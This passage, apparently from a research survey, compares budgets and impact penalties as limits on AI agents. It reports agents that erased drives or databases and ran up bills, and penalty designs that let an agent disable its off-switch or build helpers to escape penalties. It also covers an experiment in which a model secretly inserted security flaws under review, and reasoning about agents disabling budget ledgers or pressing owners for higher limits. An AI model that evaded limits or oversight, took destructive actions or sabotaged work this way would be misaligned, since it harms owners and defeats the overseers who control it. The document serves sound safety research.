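Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software package that runs the model, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. Ye and Tan compared the limits in eight of them, including LangGraph, CrewAI, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Amazon Bedrock:

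| Limit | Frameworks with full support | Frameworks with partial support |
|---|---|---|
| Number of iterations | 8 | 0 |
| Running time | 8 | 0 |
| Tokens | 7 | 1 |
| Rate of calls | 4 | 4 |

They found that none of the eight had a cost budget or a rule for dividing a budget among helpers. A token limit caps the model bill but not the cost of rented servers or paid outside services, which made up the whole DN42 bill.

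An owner who wants to limit an agent's total tool calls has to limit the number of requests as well as the calls in each one. Microsoft's Agent Framework has included a component called the Harness since July 2026. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that its documented limits include a cap on tool calls per request and an optional bound on how often the agent starts again. With a cap of ten calls per request, an agent that makes 1,500 requests can still make 15,000 calls.

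### Limits in payment and billing systems

A prepaid wallet can cap spending only if it doesn't refill automatically. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that an agent belonging to Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the billing company Maxio, had spent $1,000 on tokens in one weekend. According to *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026), Jenkins had set the wallet to charge his card another $1,000 whenever the balance reached zero.

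The wallet limited the size of each payment but not the total, like an energy tank that a supervisor refills on demand. Jenkins told Fortune that the sum was "not that much" but annoying for one weekend. A monthly limit on refills would have capped the loss while keeping the convenience.

Cloud billing alerts are weaker still, because they notify the owner but don't stop the spending. InfoQ (2026) reports that they lag about a day behind it. At the average rate in the DN42 case, the operator passed $100 in about 22 minutes. An alert set at that amount would have arrived after the agent had stopped and the bill had passed $6,500. A daily alert would also have come too late for the accounting agent, whose loop took less than an hour.

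An owner can test whether a spending cap halts an agent by setting the cap to $1, giving the agent a task that costs $2, and checking that the work stops.

### What incident records cannot show

These cases show in some detail how certain failures can happen, but not how often, because nobody has counted the agents that did similar work without trouble. Ten reports of erased drives could come from ten thousand users or ten million, and the risk per user would differ by a factor of a thousand.

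The public records also over-represent dramatic losses. If Replit had already separated the two databases, the same command would have erased test data, and Lemkin might have restored it without telling anyone. We could learn almost as much about the agent from a near miss like this as from the real incident, but near misses rarely reach a journalist or an incident database.

Limits that work are hard to notice. When a cap stops a loop at $50, the owner sees an unfinished task and perhaps a line in a log. Published incidents therefore come mostly from systems whose limits were missing or badly chosen, and are weak evidence of how well good limits perform. They also leave out the drawbacks of limits, such as useful jobs that a cap stopped halfway.

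The quality of the records varies too. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) describes the tool as "bypassing safeguards", but The Register mentions only that the deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin. The summary also omits the user's backup, which greatly reduced the loss. A post on Google's developer forum, *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), describes an Antigravity agent erasing a C drive in July 2026. This is one user's unconfirmed report, but if true, it would show that the problem persisted eight months after the first case.

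Planned observation avoids some of these problems. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues describe eleven failures from two weeks in which twenty researchers worked with live agents that had email accounts, files and a command line. Because the researchers knew which agents they were watching and for how long, a study of this kind could also record near misses. But Shapira and colleagues chose the eleven cases as representative examples, and some of the researchers were deliberately attacking the agents, so the number is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

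Companies that run agents could use their own logs to measure how often a limit prevented harm and how often it only blocked useful work. They would need to record every action, every refusal and the limit that caused it, and then have someone judge a random sample of the refusals.

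## Impact penalties: definitions, formal problems and test results

Every budget described so far depends on a list of charges, so it gives no protection against an action that nobody thought to list. Impact penalties are meant to work without such a list. They reduce the agent's reward whenever it changes the world beyond what its task requires.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has to carry a box across a room without breaking any vases. The designer could subtract points for a broken vase, but would then also need penalties for harming anything else in the room, such as a lamp or a cat. A flat ban on irreversible changes is no better, because it would stop a cooking robot from breaking eggs for an omelette. A penalty with the right weight is larger than the reward for saving a few seconds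 by walking through the vase, but smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

### Low impact as a general goal

An AI with the goal of filtering spam could achieve it by shutting down the internet. Designers can add exceptions to the goal, but the more the AI can do, the more exceptions they need. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving the AI this objective instead:

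$$U=u-\lambda R .$$

The function $u$ scores the task, $R$ measures how much the AI changes the world, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that change. The designer caps $u$ at a level that is easy to approach and leaves $R$ uncapped, so a little more task success can never outweigh a huge impact.

The baseline is the world in which the AI never came on. To give that world a definite probability, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal arrives and $\neg X$ the event that it doesn't. The AI describes each possible future by a long list of values $V$ and compares how likely each list is in the two cases:

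$$R=\max_v\big|P(V=v\mid X)-P(V=v\mid\neg X)\big| .$$

The list might include the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and millions or billions of other variables. None matters much individually, but the hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

Comparing probabilities instead of outcomes avoids penalizing an AI for accidents that nobody could foresee. Suppose an AI serves apricots for breakfast to an unpredictable voter, who picks a different candidate because of them and thereby decides a close election. The effect is large, but the AI could not have predicted it, so the probabilities barely change and $R$ stays small.

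An impact penalty makes it harder to get useful work out of an AI, because useful work is also an impact. A designer could start with a very large penalty weight $\lambda$, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI acts. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that one small reduction in $\lambda$ might take the AI straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour. There may be no value of $\lambda$ at which the AI acts safely, since news that it did anything could spread and affect the economy or the future of AI.

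One of Armstrong and Levinstein's workarounds uses two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One outputs the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. Each treats the other as switched off and counts its own output as harmless, because the laser would miss without the other coordinate. Together they deflect the asteroid. The method fails if the AIs can observe each other. The example also points to a weakness Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge, that many AIs with a low impact each can have a large impact together. They suggest a patch for this but don't prove that there are no other gaps.

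### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Later researchers wanted measures that a program could calculate. Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's reward at each step as

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ is the baseline state, and $d$ measures how far apart they are.

The simplest choice of $d$ depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. This gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. It also fails when every route to the goal involves an irreversible step. In one test world, a box blocks the way. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays forever, or to the right, where it remains movable. But after pushing it right, the agent is on the far side and cannot restore the exact starting position, so both moves receive the same penalty.

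Relative reachability instead counts how many states become harder to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac1{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states and $R(s;x)$ is the probability that an agent starting in $s$ can reach $x$. A discounted version also gives lower values to states that take longer to reach. Once the box is in the corner, the agent can't reach any state in which the box is elsewhere, so pushing it there now gets a larger penalty than pushing it right.

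Attainable utility preservation measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$, which it doesn't try to maximise. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward of that kind the agent could still collect after taking action $a$, with later rewards discounted. If $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, the agent's new reward is

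$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)} .$$

Alex Turner explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the designer specifies only part of the goal, such as crossing a room, and the penalty has to account for the rest. The method relies on goals being correlated. Spilled paint interferes with many uses of a factory floor, probably including the one the designer failed to specify. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many random goals may therefore also preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

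### The vase example by hand

Suppose a vase can be in only three states: on a conveyor belt, safely on the floor, or broken. The agent can move an intact vase between the belt and the floor, and a vase left on the belt will eventually fall off and break. The agent can therefore reach all three states while the vase is intact, but only the broken state after it breaks.

If the agent smashes a vase that would otherwise have stayed on the floor, two of the three states become unreachable, so the relative reachability penalty is 2/3. The attainable utility penalty in this example uses two extra goals, "have an intact vase" and "have a pile of shards", each worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it. Smashing the vase reduces the first from 1 to 0 and leaves the second at 1, so the average change is 1/2.

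With several such vases, the relative reachability penalty barely grows after the first few are broken, which Krakovna and colleagues do not discuss. Breaking $m$ vases leaves only one state in $3^m$ reachable, so the penalty is $1-3^{-m}$. That is 67% of the maximum for one vase, 89% for two, 96% for three and 99.6% for five, so the measure hardly distinguishes breaking five vases from breaking a hundred. Attainable utility with one extra goal per vase would add the same amount for each broken vase, but someone would have to know that vases matter.

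### Baselines and the incentives they create

In the formulas, $s'$ or $\varnothing$ stands for what would have happened otherwise. Each definition of this baseline that researchers have tried can reward bad behaviour.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent can reduce its penalty by preventing changes that people make. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a restaurant's conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The customer can't undo eating the sushi, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

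If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the agent receives no penalty for the customer's meal, because it would have happened anyway. But this baseline can reward the agent for undoing its own good work. Suppose the agent earns 50 points for lifting the vase off the belt. If it had done nothing, the vase would now be broken. If the penalty counts gains in reachability as well as losses, the intact vase adds a penalty of 2/3 at every step. With a weight of 10 and 15 steps left, the agent would lose 100 points. It scores higher if it collects its 50 points and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behaviour that Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In this example, the incentive disappears if only losses count, because rescuing the vase doesn't make any state unreachable.

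A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent receives one penalty for rescuing the vase and none for leaving it on the floor, so it has no reason to put it back. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, doing nothing for one step would not save it, so the baseline also includes the broken vase and the agent receives no penalty for it.

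Turner and colleagues show how large this error can be. Suppose an agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and the only extra goal earns 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 points. Waiting one step and then disabling the switch is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1 point before scaling, although the real alternative is shutdown, which is worth nothing.

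The remedy is to simulate several steps of inaction after both the action and the alternative, but this requires a model of the world and can leave the agent no incentive to prevent damage it has set in motion. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it does nothing afterwards, the wind will knock over a vase, so it is penalized for the vase as soon as it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door, even though this kind of offsetting would be desirable. Lindner and colleagues conclude that existing baselines either allow all offsetting or remove every incentive for it, and that a new baseline is needed.

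Doing nothing is also sometimes dangerous. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent whose baseline is doing nothing would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

The designer also has to decide whether to penalise gains in ability. If the penalty covers only losses, an agent can disable its off-switch without incurring it, because staying on increases what the agent can do. Penalising both gains and losses discourages this, but also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

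### The helper objection

Attainable utility preservation measures the abilities of a single agent. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that the agent could get around the penalty by building a helper. In the essay's example, the penalty depends on how quickly the agent itself could reach a red button. A helper could then rearrange everything else, as long as the agent could still reach the button just as quickly.

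An agent that makes paperclips might build a second paperclip maker that has no impact penalty. If this helper takes over a steelworks and locks the agent out, the agent's own abilities stay roughly the same, so its penalty is small even though the world has changed a great deal. The agent may also be penalized for building the helper, but only once if the penalty uses a stepwise baseline.

The objection is strongest against penalties meant to limit an agent's power, because the helper can hold the power instead. It is weaker against penalties meant to prevent irreversible damage. If the helper smashes the only vase, the agent can no longer have an intact one either, and a penalty with a long enough time horizon will include that loss. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure should also do better, because it compares the state of the whole world and would include the takeover of a steelworks,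 whoever was responsible. But it is much harder to calculate.

Another reply is to make every helper inherit the penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate objectives and requires any program it starts to have the same five. In order of priority, they are deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The impact term is a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that cannot observe the whole state. The task reward has an upper limit, and the weights are far enough apart that the task reward can never outweigh the other four objectives.

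Nayebi proves a bound on the probability that, under these rules, the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. The bound grows in proportion to the errors in the learned objectives and in the agent's planning. Nayebi assumes inheritance, so the result doesn't show that an agent would choose to pass its objectives on. The rule also doesn't seem to cover a person the agent pays or a program that was already running. If an attacker changes an agent's objectives, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

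Nayebi's ranking may also make the agent too passive. If ordinary task steps slightly change the abilities that the impact term measures, doing nothing will always score better than doing the task.

### Tests in gridworlds

The first tests used gridworlds, small boards of squares that an agent moves around. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes on the sushi, vase and box worlds, with 20 random seeds for each design. They scaled the results so that 0 meant the bad behaviour and 1 the best possible performance.

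Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world, 0.98 in the vase world and 0 in the box world. Relative reachability with a starting-state baseline solved the box world but scored 0 in the sushi world. Its discounted version, with a baseline of inaction from the start, scored 0 in the vase world. A badly designed penalty was therefore much worse than none in two of the three worlds. Relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three worlds with the stepwise baseline.

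For each design, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best true performance, which includes the side effects that the agent's reward leaves out. A designer who could measure those side effects in a real environment would need an impact penalty less. The results therefore show how well a penalty can work once it is well tuned, but they don't measure how easy the tuning is.

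Turner and colleagues used five worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
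| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction from the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, only losses count | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The failures match the incentives described above. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized gains, so the table is mainly evidence about those two design choices.

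Five random extra goals were enough to prevent side effects, which supports the idea that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals are correlated, at least in such small worlds. The successful agent had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead, while a version without a model disabled the off-switch.

### Tests in the SafeLife game

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a large grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, but damage to green cells does not affect its reward.

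These worlds have billions of states, too many for the gridworld methods. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, therefore used a single extra goal. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into one number, which became the reward for the extra goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning to maximise that reward, and the last 3.9 million learning the actual task with the penalty in place.

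They measured side effects by how far the green cells at the end differed from where they would have been without the agent. The table compares the results with those of an agent that trained without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a still world | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
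| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A single goal reduced side effects in all four tasks, which is surprising because nobody chose it for its relevance. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns reduces the agent's ability to pursue almost any goal.

The experiments also tested a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. Agents trained with it caused fewer side effects than those trained with attainable utility in two of the still worlds, but they usually earned no reward when new cells appeared at random. The sushi example shows the same weakness: a starting-state baseline penalizes changes the agent didn't cause.

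The tests used the levels that the agents had trained on, and the penalty did not prevent damage during training. The agent's behavior also depended heavily on the penalty's weight, which was 0.1 in the main experiments. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Recent work on language models has mostly measured side effects instead of penalising them. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for when a coding agent finishes its task but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls. Such cases are easy to miss because the user sees a finished task.

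*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program compared the agent's changes with that list. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal.

The second figure overstates how often agents complete a task but also make unauthorised changes. In 45 tasks, the request was ambiguous and the agent was supposed to ask a question before acting. Those tasks had no goal to meet, so every run counted as meeting the goal, and any change counted as a violation. Excluding those tasks, the figure was 4.1%. Across all tasks, the rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although Qwen met the goal slightly more often. The test measures whether changes were authorised,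 not whether they were harmful, and it requires someone to specify in advance what each user has authorised.

Training on examples of wrong actions is one way to discourage them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that adding such examples worked no better than training on correct ones alone. None of the trained agents learned to ask which contact the user meant when the request was ambiguous.

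### Calibrating the weight during use

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt attainable utility preservation to language models. They identify three limitations of the original method: it requires the value of every extra goal, it provides no principled way to choose the weight, and it gives no guarantee about how often the agent does harm.

Their system chooses among several actions that an agent proposes, one of which is a cautious baseline action $a_0$, such as doing nothing. The agent gives each action a score $U(s,a)$. Other programs, called overseers, score the same actions, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for an action and for the baseline:

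$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)| .$$

The system takes the action with the highest $U-\lambda\Delta$. It then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target loss rate and $\eta$ is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.3, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015.

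The guarantee follows from adding up these adjustments. After $n$ decisions, the weight has changed by $\eta$ times the difference between the total loss and $n\alpha$. The weight also has a ceiling. Above some threshold $\bar\lambda$, the penalty always outweighs the agent's preference and the system takes the baseline action. That action causes no loss, so the weight falls again. It can therefore never exceed $\bar\lambda+\eta$, which gives

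$$\frac1n\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\ell_t\;\le\;\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{n}.$$

For example, if the threshold is 3, the starting weight is 0 and the step size is 0.3, the last term is 3.7 percentage points after 300 decisions and 0.4 after 3,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

The proof requires a baseline action that never causes a loss. It also requires at least one overseer to score every other action differently from the baseline. If all the overseers score a harmful action the same as the baseline, no weight is large enough to block it. Someone also has to observe the losses, though Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee weakens only slightly when these observations have limited delays or random errors.

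The main experiment used 300 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort, and the least thorough solution was the baseline. In half of the cases on average, Sonnet had a secret instruction to insert a security flaw into the most thorough solution. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed every solution, each with four random files from the project for context.

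| Target | Solutions with an inserted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The flaw rate stayed close to the target or below it, as the theorem predicts. With a 5% target, however, the system solved only seven more problems than the baseline and let through 15 flawed solutions. The method also uses up the losses it is allowed, because the weight keeps falling as long as losses stay below the target, and the system takes more risks until losses occur.

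The experiment gave the system ideal feedback, because the researchers knew immediately which solutions contained an inserted flaw. A company might not learn of a flaw for months.

When the share of sabotaged solutions suddenly rose from 20% to 80%, the system let through 6.1%, compared with a target of 5%. A majority vote among the overseers, with a threshold that also adapted, let through 18.2%. This is good evidence that the weight adapts quickly when it receives accurate feedback.

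In a text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical choices, violations fell from 21.5% without a penalty to 10.9% with a 10% target, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In a second game, violations fell from 30% to 8.2%, and reward fell by about a quarter. In both games, the baseline was the action with the fewest violations under the labels that also defined the loss, so the condition that the baseline be harmless was met by construction.

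Overman and Bayati also compared their adaptive-weight method with fixed-weight attainable utility preservation in a gridworld where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. At nearly the same violation rate, about 23%, the adaptive method earned a reward of 70, against 62 for the fixed weight. The adaptive weight helped the agent choose when to take risks, but in two sample runs it did slightly more harm in total, with less in summer (61 against 88) and more in winter (55 against 19).

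The language-model experiments provide little evidence about attainable utility itself, since the overseers' scores are opinions about an action, not measurements of what the agent could still achieve. One drawback does carry over. The penalty counts differences in both directions, so it also penalizes a solution that every reviewer considers cleaner than the baseline.

### Problems that remain open

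Lindner and colleagues consider impact penalties promising but find unsolved problems in all three parts: the baseline, the measure of change and the weight. The measure doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. In their example, a chemical plant is penalised for each kilogram of waste. If one process releases a lot of harmless oxygen and another releases a little poison, the penalty is lower for the poison. No weight fixes this, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one still allows the poison. Designers can choose extra goals that reflect what people value, but this brings back the difficulty of specifying everything that matters.

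Impact penalties also work poorly in environments that are sensitive to small changes. If every small movement eventually changes the weather, every action leads to a very different outcome from doing nothing, so the agent either stays still or has a penalty weight too low to prevent real harm. The problem is worse for an agent that predicts consequences more accurately, because it foresees more of these differences. Lindner and colleagues recommend returning to Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities, which nobody had turned into a working method by 2021.

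The most progress since then has been in choosing the weight. Overman and Bayati's system finds a suitable one during use, but only for losses that someone has defined and can observe. If an agent causes a kind of harm that nobody thought to measure, the recorded loss is zero and the system lowers the weight. Overman and Bayati also consider the method poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because the average loss rate can be low even when one occurs.

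## Budgets and impact penalties compared on the same cases

A budget and an impact penalty can use the same measure of impact and still lead an agent to act differently. Let $u(a)$ be the reward for an action $a$ and $I(a)$ its impact. With a penalty, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

$$u(a)-\lambda I(a).$$

With a budget, it takes the action with the highest $u(a)$ among those that keep its total impact at or below a ceiling $B$.

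Suppose the weight $\lambda$ is 2 and the ceiling is 20. An action worth 100 with an impact of 30 scores 40 after the penalty, which is better than doing nothing, so an agent with the penalty takes it. The budget forbids the action because its impact exceeds the ceiling. If the same opportunity comes up a thousand times, the agent with the penalty takes it every time, for a total impact of 30,000.

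Below the ceiling, the budget is more permissive than the penalty. An action worth 1 with an impact of 15 scores −29 after the penalty, but the budget allows it. An agent has no reason to save its remaining budget unless it expects to need it later.

### When a weight reproduces a ceiling

In some problems, a penalty with the right weight leads to the same choice as a ceiling. Suppose an agent can choose any amount of impact $x$, and its reward is $60x-x^2$, so each extra unit earns less than the one before. With a ceiling of 20, it chooses $x=20$, where one more unit would earn about 20. A penalty with a weight of 20 makes the score $40x-x^2$, which is also highest at $x=20$.

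This is an example of Lagrangian duality, in which a penalty proportional to a quantity replaces a limit on it. The right weight for the penalty, called the Lagrange multiplier, is how much the best achievable result would improve per unit of a small increase in the limit. Lindner and colleagues note that the weight of an impact penalty can be read as the multiplier on an implied limit.

The match depends on the designer knowing the reward. If the agent's learned reward is actually $100x-x^2$, the same weight gives a score of $80x-x^2$, and the agent chooses an impact of 40, twice the intended limit. A ceiling of 20 would still limit the impact to 20. Designers add impact penalties because they suspect the reward is wrong, so they can't rely on it to set the weight.

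Armstrong and Levinstein's cap on the task reward partly solves this problem. If the cap is 100 and the penalty weight is 2, a plan with an impact above 50 scores less than doing nothing, however inaccurate its reward is. If the designer also knows that a useful plan has a reward of 40 and an impact of 5, any weight between 2 and 8 allows that plan and rules out every plan with an impact above 50. But this works only if the agent maximises the formula.

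### When no weight works

The match can fail even if the designer knows every reward exactly. Suppose an agent has three plans and the ceiling is 20:

| Plan | Reward | Impact | Score with weight 1.9 | Score with weight 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest plan | 30 | 20 | −8 | −12 |
| Large plan | 100 | 50 | 5 | −5 |

The agent chooses the modest plan under the budget, but not under any penalty weight. It takes the large plan when the weight is below 2 and does nothing when the weight is above 2. Lowering the weight therefore moves the agent directly from inaction to a plan that exceeds the ceiling, which is the jump Armstrong and Levinstein warned about. Lowering it in smaller steps would not help, because no weight is both safe and useful.

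Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same thing can happen in a smooth problem with one variable. They conclude that a weighted sum can reach only some of the trade-offs between reward and constraint unless the problem is convex, as it was in the earlier example with diminishing returns. Training a neural network is rarely a convex problem.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) seems to contradict this. It proves that weights and ceilings give the same set of best trade-offs if rewards are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. The proof covers constraints on averages and policies that can choose actions at random.

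In the three-plan example, an agent could take the large plan 40% of the time and otherwise do nothing. Its average impact would be 20 and its average reward 40, which beats the modest plan. But each time it took the large plan, it would exceed the ceiling by 30. The theorem therefore doesn't help with a limit that must hold on every run.

The weight for this mixture is 2, at which the large plan and doing nothing both score zero, so an agent with that weight could just as well take the large plan every time. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show the same difficulty in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with a patrol robot. The robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the rest as possible in the corridor between them. No fixed set of weights ensures that it divides its time correctly.

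They keep adjusting the weights while the robot works. A room's weight rises when the robot has spent too little time there and falls when it has spent enough. Under their assumptions, the robot then meets both requirements in the long run with probability one. The adjustment can never stop, because the policy for any single set of weights may be bad. Overman and Bayati's method similarly adjusts an impact penalty's weight after each observed loss.

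*IR$^3$* (2026) proposes the same kind of adjustment during training, to stop language models from exploiting flaws in their reward.

### Are ceilings too rigid?

Alex Turner, who helped develop attainable utility preservation, once argued that constraints are too rigid for general use and that an agent should make smooth tradeoffs between impact and success. Turner no longer endorses the list of criteria that included this view, but the objection deserves an answer.

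Suppose an agent has used 19 of its 20 units when a pipe bursts, and closing the valve has an impact of 3. The budget blocks the agent from closing it, while a penalty with a weight of 2 subtracts only 6 points from the value of stopping a flood. A designer can reserve units for emergencies if someone foresees the need, or let a person approve exceptions if someone is available to do so.

Ramirez and colleagues argue for ceilings but accept part of this objection. They recommend penalties for preferences and for indirect measures with no clear threshold, where a strict limit would be sharper than the problem justifies. Most impact measures are of this kind, since nobody knows how much harm 20 units of impact represents. By contrast, a company can say it cannot afford to lose more than $250,000. The objection is therefore much weaker against a ceiling on money than against a ceiling on abstract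 impact.

Where a clear threshold exists, a ceiling is usually easier to work with. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights brought it within a percentage point of that target, although a finer search might have found one that did. When the weight was adjusted automatically, the classifier hit the target at 15 of 20 adjustment speeds. Its accuracy was then 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest.

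Another argument for a ceiling is that it makes developers more accountable. Raising a limit from $250,000 to $500,000 is an obvious change of policy, whereas lowering a penalty weight from 2 to 1 can have the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

### Who enforces the limit

The comparison so far assumes that the agent follows its formula exactly, which a trained network might not. A penalty works only as far as training succeeds, whereas a budget enforced from outside holds regardless of what the policy has learned. A budget used only in training is no safer than a penalty in this respect, because a model that meets it on the training data can exceed it on new data, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge.

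The strength of a penalty is also hard to judge when its designers can't see the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. *MONA* (2025) makes this point about methods that limit how far a model optimises a flawed reward. An overseer who can't detect the exploitation can't tell whether the setting is too weak.

An agent can have a reason to get round either kind of limit. If a budget of 20 blocks the earlier action, which is worth 100 and has an impact of 30, a way round the budget is worth 100 to the agent. With a penalty weight of 2, doing the same thing with no measured impact would gain the agent 60 by avoiding the penalty. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this an instrumental pressure to find loopholes in the measure. The pressure grows as a more capable agent can consider more options.

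An agent that maximises reward under a budget would gain by disabling the ledger, because the budget is not part of its objective. An agent that maximises reward minus impact would have less reason to delete its penalty, because it would then go on to do things that score badly by its present objective. This protection disappears if the penalty counts only immediate effects, since deleting the penalty has little immediate effect.

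Both kinds of agent could also try to influence people. An agent under a budget might press its owner for a higher limit. According to Arbital, an impact-penalized agent that plans over several tasks might steer its programmers towards tasks with less impact, or get them to mistakenly exempt some consequences from the penalty.

### Five cases

The table applies three kinds of budget and an impact penalty to five cases. In the loss-priced budget, which Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose, the charge is an estimate of the unrecoverable loss. In the valve case, a robot arm opens a water valve and shuts down, and the room floods overnight.

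| Case | Joule budget | Count budget | Loss-priced budget | Impact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An arm presses the start button of a hoist | Allows it | Allows it | Blocks it if the price includes what the hoist does | Discourages it if the agent predicts what the hoist does |
| One command deletes a database | Does not apply | Allows it, unless deletions have their own limit | Blocks it if the program recognises the command | Discourages it, but a large reward can outweigh the penalty |
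| Fifty agents buy at once | Does not apply | Limits the number of orders but not their size | Limits the total loss if the agents share a ledger and the prices are right | Counts each agent's effect separately |
| An arm opens a valve and shuts down | Allows it | Allows it | Blocks it if the price covers the whole night | Depends on how far ahead the measure looks |
| An agent builds a helper | Misses work by the helper's own motors | Works if the helper shares the agent's allowance | Works if the helper shares the agent's ledger | May miss what the helper does |

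Pressing the hoist's button takes 0.015 J whether the space under the load is empty or someone is standing there, so a joule budget or a count budget cannot distinguish the two cases. A loss-priced budget or an impact penalty can distinguish them only with a camera and a model that connects the button to the load.

**The deleted database.** A limit of zero deletions is the simplest protection, because nobody has to assign a value to the data or predict the consequences. An impact penalty can fail even if it measures the impact correctly. If the deletion has an impact of 30 and finishing the job is worth 100, the agent deletes the database.

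**The purchasing agents.** To protect the company's $250,000, a count budget has to limit the agents to five orders a day, because each order could be for $50,000 and lose everything. But the median order is only about $15,000, and the company normally recovers three quarters of its value, so five typical orders would lose about $19,000. The loss-priced budget charges 52% of an order's value, which allows about 32 orders of $15,000.

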